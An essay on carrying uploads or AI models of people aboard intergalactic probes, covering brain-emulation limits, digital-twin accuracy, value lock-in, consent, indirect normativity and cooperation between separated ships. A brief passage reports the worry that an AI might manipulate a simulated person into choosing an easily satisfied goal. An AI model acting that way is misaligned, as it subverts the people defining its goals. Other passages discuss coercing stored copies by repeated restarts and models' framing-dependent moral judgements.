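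His argument is strong for written instructions, which take up very little space, but weaker for uploads. At 10¹⁶ bits, one upload adds about 0.02 per cent to the mass of a 30-gram probe. Suppose Alice and Bob put the same energy into otherwise identical probes that travel at about 0.99c, and only Alice's carries an upload. Over a billion light-years, hers would arrive about 3,400 years after Bob's. She could make up for this by using 0.02 per cent more energy, but in Sandberg's model even differences that small can decide who wins every star. If dust limits both probes to the same speed, carrying the upload takes a little more energy but doesn't delay her. She could also send written instructions first and the uploads later on a heavier ship.

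### How far brain emulation has got

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish an emulation, which reproduces the internal processes that make a brain behave as it does, from a simulation, which only matches the behaviour. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, the model would probably invent one. An emulation would find the memory or report that there wasn't one. An upload has to be an emulation. A predictive model could in principle be either, but at present it is always a simulation.

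By September 2025, researchers had made complete wiring diagrams, known as connectomes, only for very small animals.

| Animal | Largest wiring diagram | What models can do |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | Whole nervous system, in about ten versions | Reproduce simple behaviour in a simulated body |
| Fruit fly | Whole adult brain | Predict how circuits for feeding and grooming respond |
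| Zebrafish larva | Whole brain scanned, with tracing still under way | Reproduce some eye movements and responses to moving scenery |
| Mouse | A cubic millimetre of cortex, with about 120,000 neurons | Represent parts of the cortex in detail |
| Human | About a cubic millimetre of cortex, with 104 neurons fully checked | Test whether computers can handle the scale, using very simple neurons |

Zanichelli and colleagues rated the models on ten measures, and none did well on all of them. No one has recorded the activity of more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once in enough detail to distinguish individual cells. Researchers also don't know which features of a brain a model needs to include. It may need hormones, the cells that support neurons, and the chemicals that adjust how neurons respond, but most models leave these out.

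The cost of tracing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the original roundworm wiring diagram to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish. Even at $100 a neuron, tracing one human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, so the eight billion uploads in the table are much further off than the weights suggest. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on the problem. Stross told Beckstead that digital uploads may be impossible in principle if the mind is inherently analogue or quantum.

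Mapping a brain at this resolution destroys it, because technicians have to cut it into very thin slices after death. Alice couldn't send an upload and carry on living at home unless someone invented a method that left the brain intact. To deliberate on the ship, the copy would also have to form new connections and drop old ones over many years, as a living brain does. Without this ability, it could state Alice's opinions as of the scan but couldn't change its mind.

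### Models built from interviews

Work on predicting individual people is moving faster. Researchers give a language model information about a person and ask it to answer as that person would, and they call the result a digital twin. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI system interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also answered surveys, played games for real money and took part in experiments, then repeated these tasks two weeks later. The latest version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model from the AI company Anthropic.

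The main test used 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and circumstances. The model's answers matched a participant's 72.8 per cent of the time when it was given the participant's interview and other survey answers, and 60.4 per cent of the time when it was given only facts such as age, sex and politics. When the participants answered the questions again two weeks later, they gave the same answer 79.5 per cent of the time.

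The twins may look closer to perfect than they are, because giving everybody the most common answer would have scored 59.3 per cent. People's own consistency is about 20 percentage points higher, and the best twins closed two-thirds of that gap. Park and colleagues also trained a smaller model on other participants' answers to the same questions, which raised the score to 75.2 per cent.

The twins did much worse on choices with money at stake. The detailed twins had an average error of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicting the average choice for everyone would have given an error of 0.28, and participants' own choices differed by 0.21 the second time. Two hours of a person's life story helped the model a good deal in predicting their survey answers, but not in predicting how they would divide money with a stranger.

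Other data suggest similar limits. Twins built from *Twin-2K-500*, a collection of more than 500 answers from each participant, reach 71.7 per cent accuracy, about 88 per cent of the consistency with which people repeat their own answers. But *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that they reproduce only about half of the behavioural effects tested. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found that twins were only slightly more accurate than a language model that treated everybody alike. The twins' answers had an average correlation of 0.20 with those of the people they represented, where 1 would be perfect. Twins can be accurate despite this weak correlation because many people give the same answers to many questions.

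*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found the same problem with personality questionnaires. Models often had a low average error because their predictions for each person stayed close to what they would have predicted for anybody. The clearest exceptions were limited to particular models and traits. Park and colleagues' newest twins look better. They matched the person they represented 73 per cent of the time and a twin with no personal information 64 per cent of the time, so the interviews and surveys made them more individual.

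### What a survey score leaves out

A survey tests whether a model can predict opinions that a person already holds. A delegate in another galaxy would face questions that Alice had never considered, such as whether a trillion short lives are better than a billion long ones, or what to do about a kind of mind that nobody had imagined before departure. She may have no opinion on them yet. The right answer would be whatever she would come to believe after years of argument, and no data set records that for anybody.

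*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) describes a test that comes closer to moral judgement. It uses data from 132 people who each made 40 choices about which patient should receive a kidney. A model has to predict 20 of a person's choices from the other 20. But all 40 choices have the same form, so a simple rule about age or health might predict many of them without representing how that person thinks. A test for a starship delegate would also have to ask for predictions about different kinds of questions from those in the examples. Researchers could, for example, give a model everything someone wrote before age 30 and see whether it could predict their moral views at 60.

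Language models also have moral tendencies of their own. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) asked models with different personas to judge moral dilemmas, and all but one of the models blamed the narrator more than human judges did. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' moral judgements also change with the language of the question, the persona and the framing of the dilemma. A ship's model of a person might therefore choose one policy for a galaxy when asked in English and another when asked in Mandarin.

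People aren't perfectly consistent either. If Alice gave the same answer to 79.5 per cent of questions when asked again two weeks later, and her changes were independent, she would have a 10 per cent chance of repeating ten answers in a row. A twin who gave Alice's answer 72.8 per cent of the time would have a 4 per cent chance of matching all ten. Alice would therefore usually fail a test that required a delegate to match every one of her earlier answers.

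In *Identity from the Outside*, Brunet (2026) proposes a more sensible standard, "climate fidelity". A climate model can't forecast the weather on a particular day decades ahead, but it can forecast what weather is likely. Similarly, a good copy of a person would have the right range of possible responses and would change over time in ways that person might have. Deliberation depends mostly on how experience changes a person. Brunet argues that this is much harder to copy than opinions and manner, which he considers easy.

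He also suggests measuring how often a judge can tell a copy from the original. If Alice's husband picks out the copy 75 per cent of the time, his advantage over guessing is 0.5, where 0 means he can't tell them apart and 1 means he always can. A stranger might see no difference in a short conversation, whereas someone close to her might notice one after months. Owners could run such tests before departure, but a copy that passed for ten years might still behave differently after ten thousand years.

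### Keeping a stored mind unchanged

*AGI and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, explains how advanced AI could preserve an institution's aims for an extremely long time. An organisation could store a detailed record of its founders' values, perhaps by uploading their minds. It could keep several copies of each mind and use error correction to repair damage. Whenever it suspected that its current leaders had drifted from the founders' values, it could restart a founder's stored mind and ask for that founder's view. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate interference would be likely to upset this arrangement.

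Finnveden later worked out what this might take for a petabyte of data, slightly less than an upload of 10¹⁶ bits. He assumed that random faults flip each bit with a probability of 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ a day, a rate taken from ordinary computer memory. Without protection, each bit would have about a 0.4 per cent chance of surviving a billion years unchanged. He proposes storing several copies of every bit and, once a day, resetting any copy that differs from the majority.

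For three stored bits, the chance that two flip in one day is about

3 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)²

which still allows around a million errors in the petabyte over a billion years. With five, three have to flip on the same day, and the whole petabyte has about a 99.99 per cent chance of surviving intact. Finnveden would also keep five separate copies in case of accidents, replacing any that failed within a day. Even if each copy had a 0.1 per cent chance of destruction every day, there would be about a 99.96 per cent chance that they never all failed together.

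The two precautions multiply the storage by 25. Finnveden thought this would be a serious burden for all of a civilisation's data but a small one for the minds of a few decision-makers. A 30-gram probe could carry about 200 uploads instead of 5,200. The probe could carry less protection and make the extra copies on arrival, but the originals would then have to survive the journey.

The voyage is the hardest part, because Finnveden's scheme needs electricity, daily checks and new hardware, and a switched-off ship has none of these. High speed helps a little by slowing time aboard. A trip of a billion light-years at 0.99c takes slightly over a billion years by clocks on Earth but about 142 million by the ship's. But at that speed thin gas hits the ship as intense radiation, and DNA breaks down gradually even without radiation. Sending several probes to each galaxy would help if the surviving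 probes could compare their copies.

Accurate storage preserves bad decision-makers as well as good ones. A dictator could send copies of his mind to every galaxy and restart from a stored copy whenever a later version showed signs of mercy.

### Thinking on the way

Kao proposes holding the long reflection during the voyage, which would give travellers thousands or even billions of years to think. They could organise their society however they liked. If they concluded that colonisation was wrong, they could turn back or, at worst, destroy themselves.

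A small ship might carry enough fuel to run a mind for part of its journey. If it could turn matter entirely into energy and run minds as efficiently as brains do, one gram would run one mind for about 140,000 years. Ten thousand years of thought, the length of MacAskill's long reflection, would take 0.07 grams. But running that mind all the way to Andromeda at half the speed of light would take about 30 grams, as much as the original payload. Larger groups would need proportionately more, and nobody knows how to fit such a power source and computer into a tiny probe.

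Turning back would be harder than Kao supposes, because the launcher stays at home and the ship carries only enough fuel to stop. The ship would have to reach a star and build a new launcher before it could return. It could destroy itself, but that would leave the territory to rivals who had not thought about the question.

Travellers would usually do better to think after they arrived than during the voyage. Under defence dominance, they could claim a star, build defences and then deliberate for as long as they wanted, with far more power. Thinking on the way would be useful mainly if they had to make an irreversible choice soon after landing, such as whether to send out more ships.

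### Drift, and critics who can't leave

No human mind has run for a thousand years, let alone a million, so nobody knows what would happen to one. Alice's upload might grow wiser, become obsessed with one idea or forget why it had come. Restarting it from its original state would prevent these changes but also discard whatever it had learned. If the ship restarted it every ten years, for example, the upload could never reach a conclusion that takes longer than ten years to work out.

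A compromise is to let each version leave notes for the next. Brunet describes something similar, a "delegate", which is a partial copy that works on one task for a limited time and leaves a short testament when it ends. A hundred ten-year sessions would give Alice a thousand years of work by people who all began as the same person. But the notes could drift too, as each version decided which arguments to pass on. After enough sessions, a fresh copy might defer to a tradition that the original Alice would have rejected.

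Brunet also conjectures that copies behave differently when they know that someone can save, reset or duplicate them. An agent that can undo its mistakes may have less reason to be cautious or keep its word. The conjecture, which he hasn't tested, depends on other conditions, including that the copy's normal behaviour depends on having something to lose. If he is right, the backups that keep Alice's values safe could make her a worse judge of choices that nobody else can undo.

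Finnveden is fairly optimistic about groups that try to find the right answer. They could repeat their thinking under many conditions and ask many people or AI systems to review the arguments. He thinks it may be hard for lots of open-minded people with plenty of time and resources to stay wrong forever. He is more pessimistic about groups that are strongly attached to their current views. A group could try to prevent any change by letting its AI systems work on engineering but never on ethics, which seems to him like a bad idea.

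A ship that carries only its owners lacks the many people Finnveden has in mind. Adding advisers fixes this only if they are free to disagree. Suppose Alice wants Bob's copy to endorse her plan, and each new way of presenting it has a 1 per cent chance of persuading him. If she can restart him after every refusal, she has a better than 99 per cent chance of succeeding within 500 attempts. The version of Bob that finally agrees won't remember the earlier attempts, and Alice may sincerely believe she has convinced him.

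She could also alter him before departure, or replace his upload with a cheaper model that agrees with her. Outsiders would struggle to check what the ship contained. Bob would be safer if his copy controlled some of the ship's equipment, could refuse to run, and kept a record that Alice couldn't erase. Those protections would give him real power aboard, so Alice would probably demand something in return.

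Even an honest mistake is more dangerous when every ship carries it. Suppose a thousand ships each have a 10 per cent chance of reaching a disastrous conclusion. If their chances are independent, about a hundred will go wrong and the rest can carry on. If they all rely on the same model of human values, there is a 10 per cent chance that every ship will go wrong. The average loss is the same, so someone who cares only about the expected total might be indifferent. Anyone who cares more about avoiding the loss of the whole future should prefer ships with different models and different people aboard. The skew towards blame reported in *Synthetic Socratic Debates* appeared in models from several developers, which is a modest example of how one fault could spread.

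### Consent and what people owe to copies

Alice can agree to send herself, but to fill a ship with advisers she needs consent from people who may gain nothing from the expedition. Refusals would also make the group less representative. If people with religious objections to uploading stayed behind, Alice would have nobody aboard who held those objections and could explain them. Someone could build predictive models of these people without their cooperation, using their letters, recordings and public records. But people who refused to send a copy might object to a model for much the same reasons. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) also points out that no set of data fully captures a person, so any such model would be incomplete.

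The number of copies makes consent difficult. Armstrong and Sandberg's fastest ships could reach 4.1 billion galaxies, with 40 probes sent to each. If every probe carried a copy of the same volunteer, he would have agreed to about 164 billion copies. Some might wake up billions of years later under an owner he had never met. He couldn't recall them if he changed his mind, and they might not share his willingness to be there. His consent on Earth seems a poor reason to keep a copy working after it has asked to stop.

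Copies may also have moral claims of their own. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that AI developers should avoid both creating systems that threaten humanity and mistreating systems that deserve moral consideration, and that these goals can conflict. Uploads illustrate the conflict. Restarting Bob from the original every ten years keeps his values stable, but over a million years it would erase a decade of his life 100,000 times. If uploads are conscious, many people would regard that as close to killing.

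Leaving a mind switched off seems less troubling, at least while it still has a fair chance of being woken. A ship could also rely on predictive models instead of running uploads, and these models may feel nothing. That is easier to believe of a model that predicts survey answers than of one that predicts how a century of argument and grief would change Alice. To predict that accurately, the model might have to do much of the same thinking as Alice would, and its owners would then have to ask whether they had unintentionally made another Alice.

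## Having separated ships work out the same agreement

Even good copies of Alice and Bob could settle on different terms if they deliberated on separate ships. Alice's copy might decide Bob should have half of whatever her ship found, while Bob's copy decided he owed her nothing. The most ambitious suggestion in the comment on Christiano's essay is that each ship work out the bargain people would have struck on Earth, then carry out its own part without hearing from the others.

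A coalition could choose a process of deliberation before departure and have every ship follow the result the process would reach. Ships might also cooperate without a pact if each can reason about what the others will do. The comment suggests that this might even happen by default, but the reasoning behind that claim is much more controversial.

### Choosing the process in advance

The idea of acting on a deliberation that hasn't taken place comes from work on AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls it "indirect normativity". A machine's designers describe a way of finding out what is good and tell the machine to follow the result, instead of telling it what is good. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) offered what he believed was the first precisely specified goal that wouldn't obviously have terrible consequences if a machine pursued it without restrictions.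 He didn't think it was an adequate way to control AI.

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* describes a proposal that starts with a mathematical model of one person's brain and a description of surroundings where that person can spend centuries thinking about what is good. The machine's goal is whatever the person comes up with. This can define the goal precisely even if nobody can compute the answer, just as the number of primes below 2 raised to the power 2¹⁰⁰ is definite though nobody could count them. The machine might still estimate the answer well by reasoning about what the person would probably conclude.

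For a group of ships, the procedure might go as follows:

1. The coalition fixes the participants' records, such as uploads or interviews, and gives every ship the same files.
2. It writes the rules, which cover the participants' surroundings, who can talk to whom, what each side would get without a deal, and how they reach a decision.
3. It sets a stopping point, such as 10,000 simulated years.
4. Each ship runs the process or predicts its result.
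5. Each ship acts on the result.

The rules have to be very specific, because what people on Earth "would have agreed" depends on how long they talked, who was strongest at the time and which children they had in the meantime. The coalition has to choose one version of this imaginary history.

Humanity may have good reason to leave the calculation to the ships. If computers were as energy-efficient as brains, simulating eight billion people for 10,000 years would use as much electricity as the world now generates in about 470 years. The Sun gives off that much energy in less than a thousandth of a second, so a colony with a swarm of collectors around its star could easily supply it.

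The simulated negotiators also shouldn't receive any news from the ship. One reader of Christiano's proposal worried that an AI might influence the imaginary person to choose a goal that was easy to satisfy, and another replied that the person should therefore take no input from the AI. On a ship, news of a rich discovery could change the terms the negotiators agreed to, while those on a poorer ship would agree to different ones. The negotiators should write a rule for each possible discovery, and the ship can then apply the one that matches what it finds.

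### Extrapolating what everyone would want

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a more inclusive process as the starting goal for an extremely powerful AI. He begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his "volition", because Fred would choose box B if he knew the facts.

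Yudkowsky wanted an AI to extend this to all of humanity and work out what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". The AI would also have to model how people would influence each other as they grew. It would act only where their extrapolated wishes agreed, and would give more weight to strong, consistent wishes. A clear, strong preference held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent.

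Yudkowsky used three rough measures of how far to trust the answer. "Spread" is how unpredictable someone's future wishes are, "muddle" is how much they contradict each other, and "distance" is how hard it would be to explain them to the person today. As these increase, the AI should become reluctant to steer people towards a particular future before it becomes reluctant to prevent one. This would suit a colonisation ship, which might be able to predict confidently that nearly everyone would forbid torture, but not how many telescopes they would want. Later in the essay, he doubted that such rules belonged in the starting design, because they might make it too hard to adopt better ones.

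If humanity's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, he wanted the attempt to fail visibly and safely. A young AI would leave the question open and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down. A ship in another galaxy would have no programmer, so the coalition would need to give it a default, such as defending its territory but leaving most of it unused. Even then, one ship might judge the predictions too chaotic and wait, while another went ahead.

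### How ships following the same process could disagree

Yudkowsky thought that different reasonable starting definitions might lead to different end points, or might all lead to much the same one. Any of several good end points might be acceptable for a single AI, but separated ships must all reach the same one, which is harder.

Small differences in the records could prevent the ships from reaching the same agreement. If 1,001 simulated people choose between two agreements by 503 votes to 498, a ship that has lost the records of six people on the winning side will get the opposite result. The surroundings matter too. A commenter on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* argued that people's moral views depend heavily on their environment, especially on how they compete for status. The same people might therefore reach different conclusions in a simulated university and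 a simulated village, so the coalition would have to specify the surroundings as carefully as the minds.

Ships that predict the result instead of running the process can also disagree because of prediction errors. Suppose the agreement has 20 yes-or-no clauses, and each ship predicts each clause correctly 99 per cent of the time. A ship has an 82 per cent chance of getting them all right. Two ships that make independent mistakes have a 67 per cent chance of agreeing on every clause.

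Ships with the same predictor and the same inputs would reach the same answer, even when it was wrong. The agreement depends on their answers matching, but this conflicts with the earlier argument for putting different models on different ships so that one mistake couldn't ruin them all. A reasonable compromise would be to use a common predictor to work out the terms between groups, and different models to decide what each group does with its own share.

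Running the whole process doesn't guarantee agreement either. Computers can round numbers differently, and in a simulation of millions of interacting people, a tiny difference could grow until they made different decisions. To prevent this, engineers could fix the order of every calculation and start every random-number generator from the same value. They would also have to stop the simulation after a set number of calculations. If it stopped when the ship needed an answer, the simulated negotiators would talk for longer on a ship with faster computers. If they favoured equal shares after 100 simulated years but changed their minds after 300, the fast ship and the slow one could carry out different agreements.

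### Cooperating without a pact

If Alice and Bob never agree on a process, their ships might still cooperate because they reason alike. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) discusses the view that someone facing a sufficiently similar opponent should cooperate, because doing so is evidence that the opponent will cooperate too, even though it doesn't cause them to. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this kind of reasoning "superrationality".

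Oesterheld illustrates this with a game based on one of Hofstadter's. Twenty people receive the same letter and can't talk to each other. Each can either give $2 to every other player or take $5. Taking the money leaves a player $5 better off whatever the others do, but each player gets $38 if everyone gives and only $5 if everyone takes. If all 20 are exact copies of one another, they will all make the same choice, so each should give.

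Giving can be worthwhile even if the players aren't exact copies. It is worthwhile if a player's choice to give raises her estimate of every other player's chance of giving by more than about 13 percentage points, because 13 per cent of $38 is about $5.

Many philosophers reject this reasoning because they think a choice should be judged only by what it causes. But even someone who takes that view would have a reason to commit herself to giving if she knew the other players would be copies of her, made tomorrow, because her commitment would cause the copies to give. Alice can use this argument to make her own ships cooperate with each other, but it doesn't cover Bob's ships, which aren't copies of hers.

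In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano wasn't convinced that people had to settle such questions themselves rather than leave them to AI. Leaving them to AI carries an extra risk for separated ships. If Alice's AI and Bob's AI settle the question after departure and reach different answers, they will no longer have a reason to expect each other to behave the same way.

The ships must also find the same terms. In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) treats this as bargaining between parties who are uncertain about each other's values and circumstances. He shows that to get all the available gains from cooperating, they must all maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's values. He suggests that the Nash bargaining solution could be a natural choice for parties who can't discuss the weights.

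The outcome depends heavily on how much weight each ship gives the two sides. Suppose each ship can create 10 units of value for its own side or 15 for the other. If both ships weight the sides equally, each helps the other side and both sides get 15. If Bob's ship gives his side double weight while Alice's still weights them equally, his ship creates 10 units for him and hers gives him 15, so Bob gets 25 and Alice gets nothing.

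Each ship also has to predict the other, which is predicting it in turn. If both tried to do this by simulation, Alice's ship would simulate Bob's ship simulating Alice's ship, and so on without end. The essay *acausal normalcy* argues that the parties could avoid this by writing arguments or formal proofs about each other's behaviour. Mathematical methods can make such proofs support each other without an infinite regress, but each ship would still need accurate knowledge of how the other reasons.

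### Sharing a find of 16 or 4 units

A simple example shows why the timing of the decision matters. Alice and Bob each send out one ship, which has an even chance of finding 16 units of resources or 4. Alice and Bob each value the square root of the total resources devoted to their own aims, wherever those resources are. The ships can't send each other anything, but Alice's ship could use half of what it finds to build what Bob wants, and Bob's ship could do the same for Alice.

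| What Alice's ship and Bob's ship find | Value to Alice if both keep everything | Value to Alice if both split every find |
|---|---|---|
| 16 and 16 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 16 and 4 | 4.00 | 3.16 |
| 4 and 16 | 2.00 | 3.16 |
| 4 and 4 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Average | 3.00 | 3.08 |

Before either ship finds anything, Alice and Bob should both prefer sharing. But once Alice's delegate knows it has found 16 units, it expects 4.00 from keeping everything and only 3.58 from sharing. It would refuse to share even if it were certain Bob's delegate would make the same choice. The policy therefore has to bind the ship before anyone knows what it will find.

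Alice could do this by programming her ship to share no matter what happens. She could also send a delegate that is "updateless", as decision theorists call it, meaning that it always follows the policy it would have committed to before it learned the facts. Either way, she may have to decide very early, because if astronomers already know that her ship is going to a rich galaxy, sharing looks like a loss even before the ship leaves.

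Early commitment can help more when the parties want different things. In another of Oesterheld's examples, two people will share control of a distant machine that makes cake, but they don't yet know whether it will make strawberry or vanilla. One person values strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and the other has the opposite preference. Each can have the machine send her some cake or send the other person 20 per cent more. If each always has the cake sent to herself, each gets an average value of 1.5. If they wait to learn the flavour and then send each other cake, the average is 1.8. If they commit beforehand to giving everything to whoever prefers the flavour, the average is 2.2, although one of them will get no cake.

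In the ship example, splitting raises the average by only 2.7 per cent. If Alice and Bob each had 100 ships with independent luck, good and bad finds would nearly cancel out within each fleet, and the gain would fall to about 0.02 per cent. The arrangement also depends on Alice and Bob caring about what happens in places they will never see. If Bob only wants comfort for himself, Alice's ship can't do anything for him from another galaxy.

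### How similar the ships must be

Alice has more to lose than to gain if Bob's ship behaves differently from hers. Her average value falls to 2.12 if her ship splits its find and his keeps everything, and rises to 3.76 if the reverse happens. Before the finds are known, splitting is therefore worthwhile only if she is more than 95 per cent confident that both ships will follow the same policy, whichever one she chooses, and few people could be that confident about a rival.

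The required confidence falls quickly as the gains from cooperation increase. If each ship could do twice as much for the other side as for its own, Alice would need to be more than 75 per cent confident. If it could do a hundred times as much, 50.5 per cent would be enough. Ships are therefore more likely to cooperate when each finds something of little use to its owner but of great value to others.

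Very large numbers can also make up for weak similarity. Oesterheld mainly considers a universe large enough to contain huge numbers of similar thinkers. If Alice's choice raises the chance of cooperation by one percentage point for each of a billion others, she can expect 10 million more of them to cooperate. Two rival groups on Earth can't rely on such large numbers.

The ships that reason most alike would probably be copies with the same values, so they would have little to trade. Oesterheld replies that people can make decisions by the same method while wanting very different things. This seems possible for AI delegates that use the same decision software, although Alice and Bob would have to choose that software together, which is close to making a pact. The evidence from humans is less reassuring, since 14 of the 20 friends and acquaintances on whom Hofstadter tried a version of his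 game in 1983 chose not to cooperate.

Similarity can be a disadvantage when the ships need to do different things. In another game that Oesterheld adapts from Hofstadter, 20 people win money only if exactly five of them reply to a letter. If they all reason identically, their best strategy is for each to reply with a probability of one in four, which succeeds about 20 per cent of the time. A coalition could avoid this problem by numbering its ships before departure and assigning a job that needs five ships to the first five.

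Some of this work took place at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research institute, but it isn't currently one of the institute's priorities, according to CLR's *Overview*.

### Whether anyone could see it fail

A named process fails if ships reach different results, or if they all reach a result that the process wouldn't have produced. The coalition could test for both problems before departure. Separate teams could install the same package on different computers and check that the answers match. They could also use the package to predict what a panel of real people would conclude after ten years of deliberation, seal the prediction, and later compare it with the panel's actual conclusion. Failing either test would be a good reason not to launch, but passing would be no more conclusive than it is for a copy of one person.

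Two ships 1,000 light-years apart could exchange results and find any mismatch 1,000 years later. Ships that had lost contact could never compare results. Even matching results wouldn't prove that people on Earth would have agreed to the same bargain, because the deliberation was imaginary. If people on Earth kept talking and reached a different agreement, events that the simulation left out might explain the difference.

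Cooperation without a pact fails when one ship shares and the other keeps everything. If the ships are close enough to see this, they could probably trade in the ordinary way, each helping only as long as the other did. Checking early whether others will cooperate could also destroy the cooperation. In a variation on the letter game, a postal worker with an excellent record of predicting the players tells one of them that 18 of the other 19 will take the money. Her own choice then provides almost no new evidence about theirs, so she has no reason to give unless she committed herself beforehand.

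This kind of cooperation is most useful to ships in galaxies that can never exchange signals, but those ships can't check whether the others are cooperating. Alice's ship could spend a billion years building what Bob wanted and never find out whether his ship had built anything for her.

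## Sending the ships first and the instructions later

Alice's ship wouldn't need to guess what people on Earth would agree to if she could send it the agreement later. In the last remedy from the comment on Christiano's essay, the ships leave as early as they must to compete, with orders to claim territory, defend it and leave it unused. People at home keep deliberating and bargaining, and send the ships instructions when they finish.

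Ord estimates that stars will radiate less than 0.1 per cent of their mass as light, so holding territory unused, like waiting at home, needn't waste much energy.

Christiano thought it fairly likely that ships would travel slowly enough for this to work. He thought people were pretty unlikely to do it, because he expected them to reach agreements before leaving, but that it would probably be "reasonably painless" if everything else failed. His main worry was that anyone who took control at home could endanger the ships too.

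### How a ship would recognise its orders

Bob might try to send Alice's ships a message telling them to hand over their galaxies, so they need a way to tell her orders from his. A digital signature lets them do this without carrying any secret that he could steal. Before departure, Alice generates two matching keys, which are large numbers. She keeps the private key at home and puts the public key on each ship. To sign a message, she runs it through a hash function, a standard calculation that reduces any text to a short "fingerprint". She then combines the fingerprint with her private key to produce the signature. Each ship uses the public key to check that the signature fits the message. If Bob changes a single word, the fingerprint changes and the check fails.

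Small numbers show how this works in RSA, a method from 1977. Alice multiplies two prime numbers, 3 and 11, to get 33. Her public key is 33 and the power 3. Because she knows the two primes, she can work out her private power, 7. If the fingerprint is 4, she raises it to the 7th power, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 16, as her signature. The ship raises 16 to the 3rd power, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the fingerprint. Anyone can split 33 into 3 and 11 and find the private power, but real keys often use numbers of more than 600 digits, which no existing computer can split.

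### Requiring everyone's signature

The same method can make the ships wait until the parties reach a bargain. Alice, Bob and every other party put their public keys on all the ships, which act only on a message that everyone has signed. Alice can't order her own ships to start building until Bob has signed the same message. The commenter doubted whether rivals could verify that a ship would follow such a rule.

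A rule that requires every party's signature fails if one party loses its key. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) held an online election whose result could be revealed only with all three trustees' keys. One trustee lost his, and the association had to nullify the election, according to Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. heise online's *WTF* reports that any two of the three keys will be enough in future.

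Suppose each of five groups has a 10 per cent chance of losing its key before the bargain is complete, and a separate 10 per cent chance that a thief copies it.

| Signatures required | Chance that the groups can't sign | Chance that a thief can |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 1 in 100,000 | 41 per cent |
| Any three | 0.9 per cent | 0.9 per cent |
| Any four | 8 per cent | 0.05 per cent |
| All five | 41 per cent | 1 in 100,000 |

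Rivals would probably insist on all five signatures, because requiring only three, which looks like the best compromise, would let three groups take everything from the other two. Each group could then split its own key among five members so that any three could sign for it. If every holder has a 10 per cent chance of losing their key or their part of one, splitting the keys cuts the chance that the groups can't sign from 41 to 4 per cent, and each group keeps its veto.

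### Catching up with a moving ship

A radio or laser message travels at the speed of light, so it will eventually catch any ship, but a fast ship can get a long way first. If we ignore the expansion of space, a ship with speed v is vt away after t years. A message that leaves T years after the ship has covered c(t − T). The two distances are equal when

t = T/(1 − v/c)

where t counts from the ship's departure.

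| Ship's speed | Message sent after 10 years | After 100 years | After 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5c | 20 years | 200 years | 20,000 years |
| 0.8c | 50 years | 500 years | 50,000 years |
| 0.99c | 1,000 years | 10,000 years | 1 million years |

These are years by Earth's clocks.

A message catches up with a ship sooner if the ship stops. A ship that travels at 0.99c to a star 100 light-years away arrives after 101 years. A message sent ten years after the ship left arrives after 110, so the ship waits nine years. Whatever the distance, the ship never waits at its destination for longer than the people at home took to decide. On a trip to a galaxy a billion light-years away, they could deliberate for 10 million years and their message would still arrive before the ship.

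A ship can also receive messages more easily once it has stopped. If it were moving away from Earth at 0.99c, the signal's waves would reach it stretched about 14 times, and data would arrive more slowly by the same factor. A 30-gram probe has no room for a large antenna, but it could build one of any size after landing. By then the message might have passed. For the galaxy a billion light-years away, people at home would have to keep repeating the message for 10 million years to be sure that the ship had stopped before the last transmission arrived. They could instead send a second ship with the message aboard.

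Cosmic expansion helps the message catch up a little, because it slows any ship that coasts. By the time the distances between galaxies have doubled, a ship that left at 0.99c is moving at about 0.96c relative to the galaxies around it, and light gains on it almost four times as fast. Ships might also stop on the way for reasons unrelated to the message. Sandberg reports calculations by Armstrong in which a ship that leaves at 0.5c and coasts gets about 4 billion light-years away. If it stops every billion years and then accelerates back to its original speed, it reaches 7.5 billion light-years, and the stops give the message several more chances to catch it.

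### How far orders and answers can travel

Even a message sent today can't reach beyond 16.5 billion light-years, according to Ord. Astronomers often describe such distances by redshift, which measures how much the universe's expansion has stretched a galaxy's light. Ord and the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) both put the limit at a redshift of about 1.8, while the older *A Map of the Universe* puts it slightly closer, at 1.69.

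This limit hardly affects the scheme, because ships travel more slowly than light and so can't get as far as a message. If ships made enough stops to keep up an average of 0.99c, people on Earth could deliberate for about 165 million years before the furthest destinations moved out of range of their instructions, or for billions of years if the ships only coasted. Ord adds that the limit would disappear if dark energy, which drives the acceleration, differed enough from the standard model.

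Getting an answer is much harder. Ord calculates that nobody could travel more than 8.2 billion light-years from Earth and still get back, or send a signal back, even at the speed of light. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, treats the 16.6 billion light-years that he estimates light can still cover as a budget. A ship going to a distance R uses up R/v of it, where v is its speed as a fraction of the speed of light, and each signal between the colony and home uses up another R. If the colony and home send n signals in turn, starting with the colony's first report, the greatest possible distance is

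R = 16.6v/(1 + nv)

in billions of light-years.

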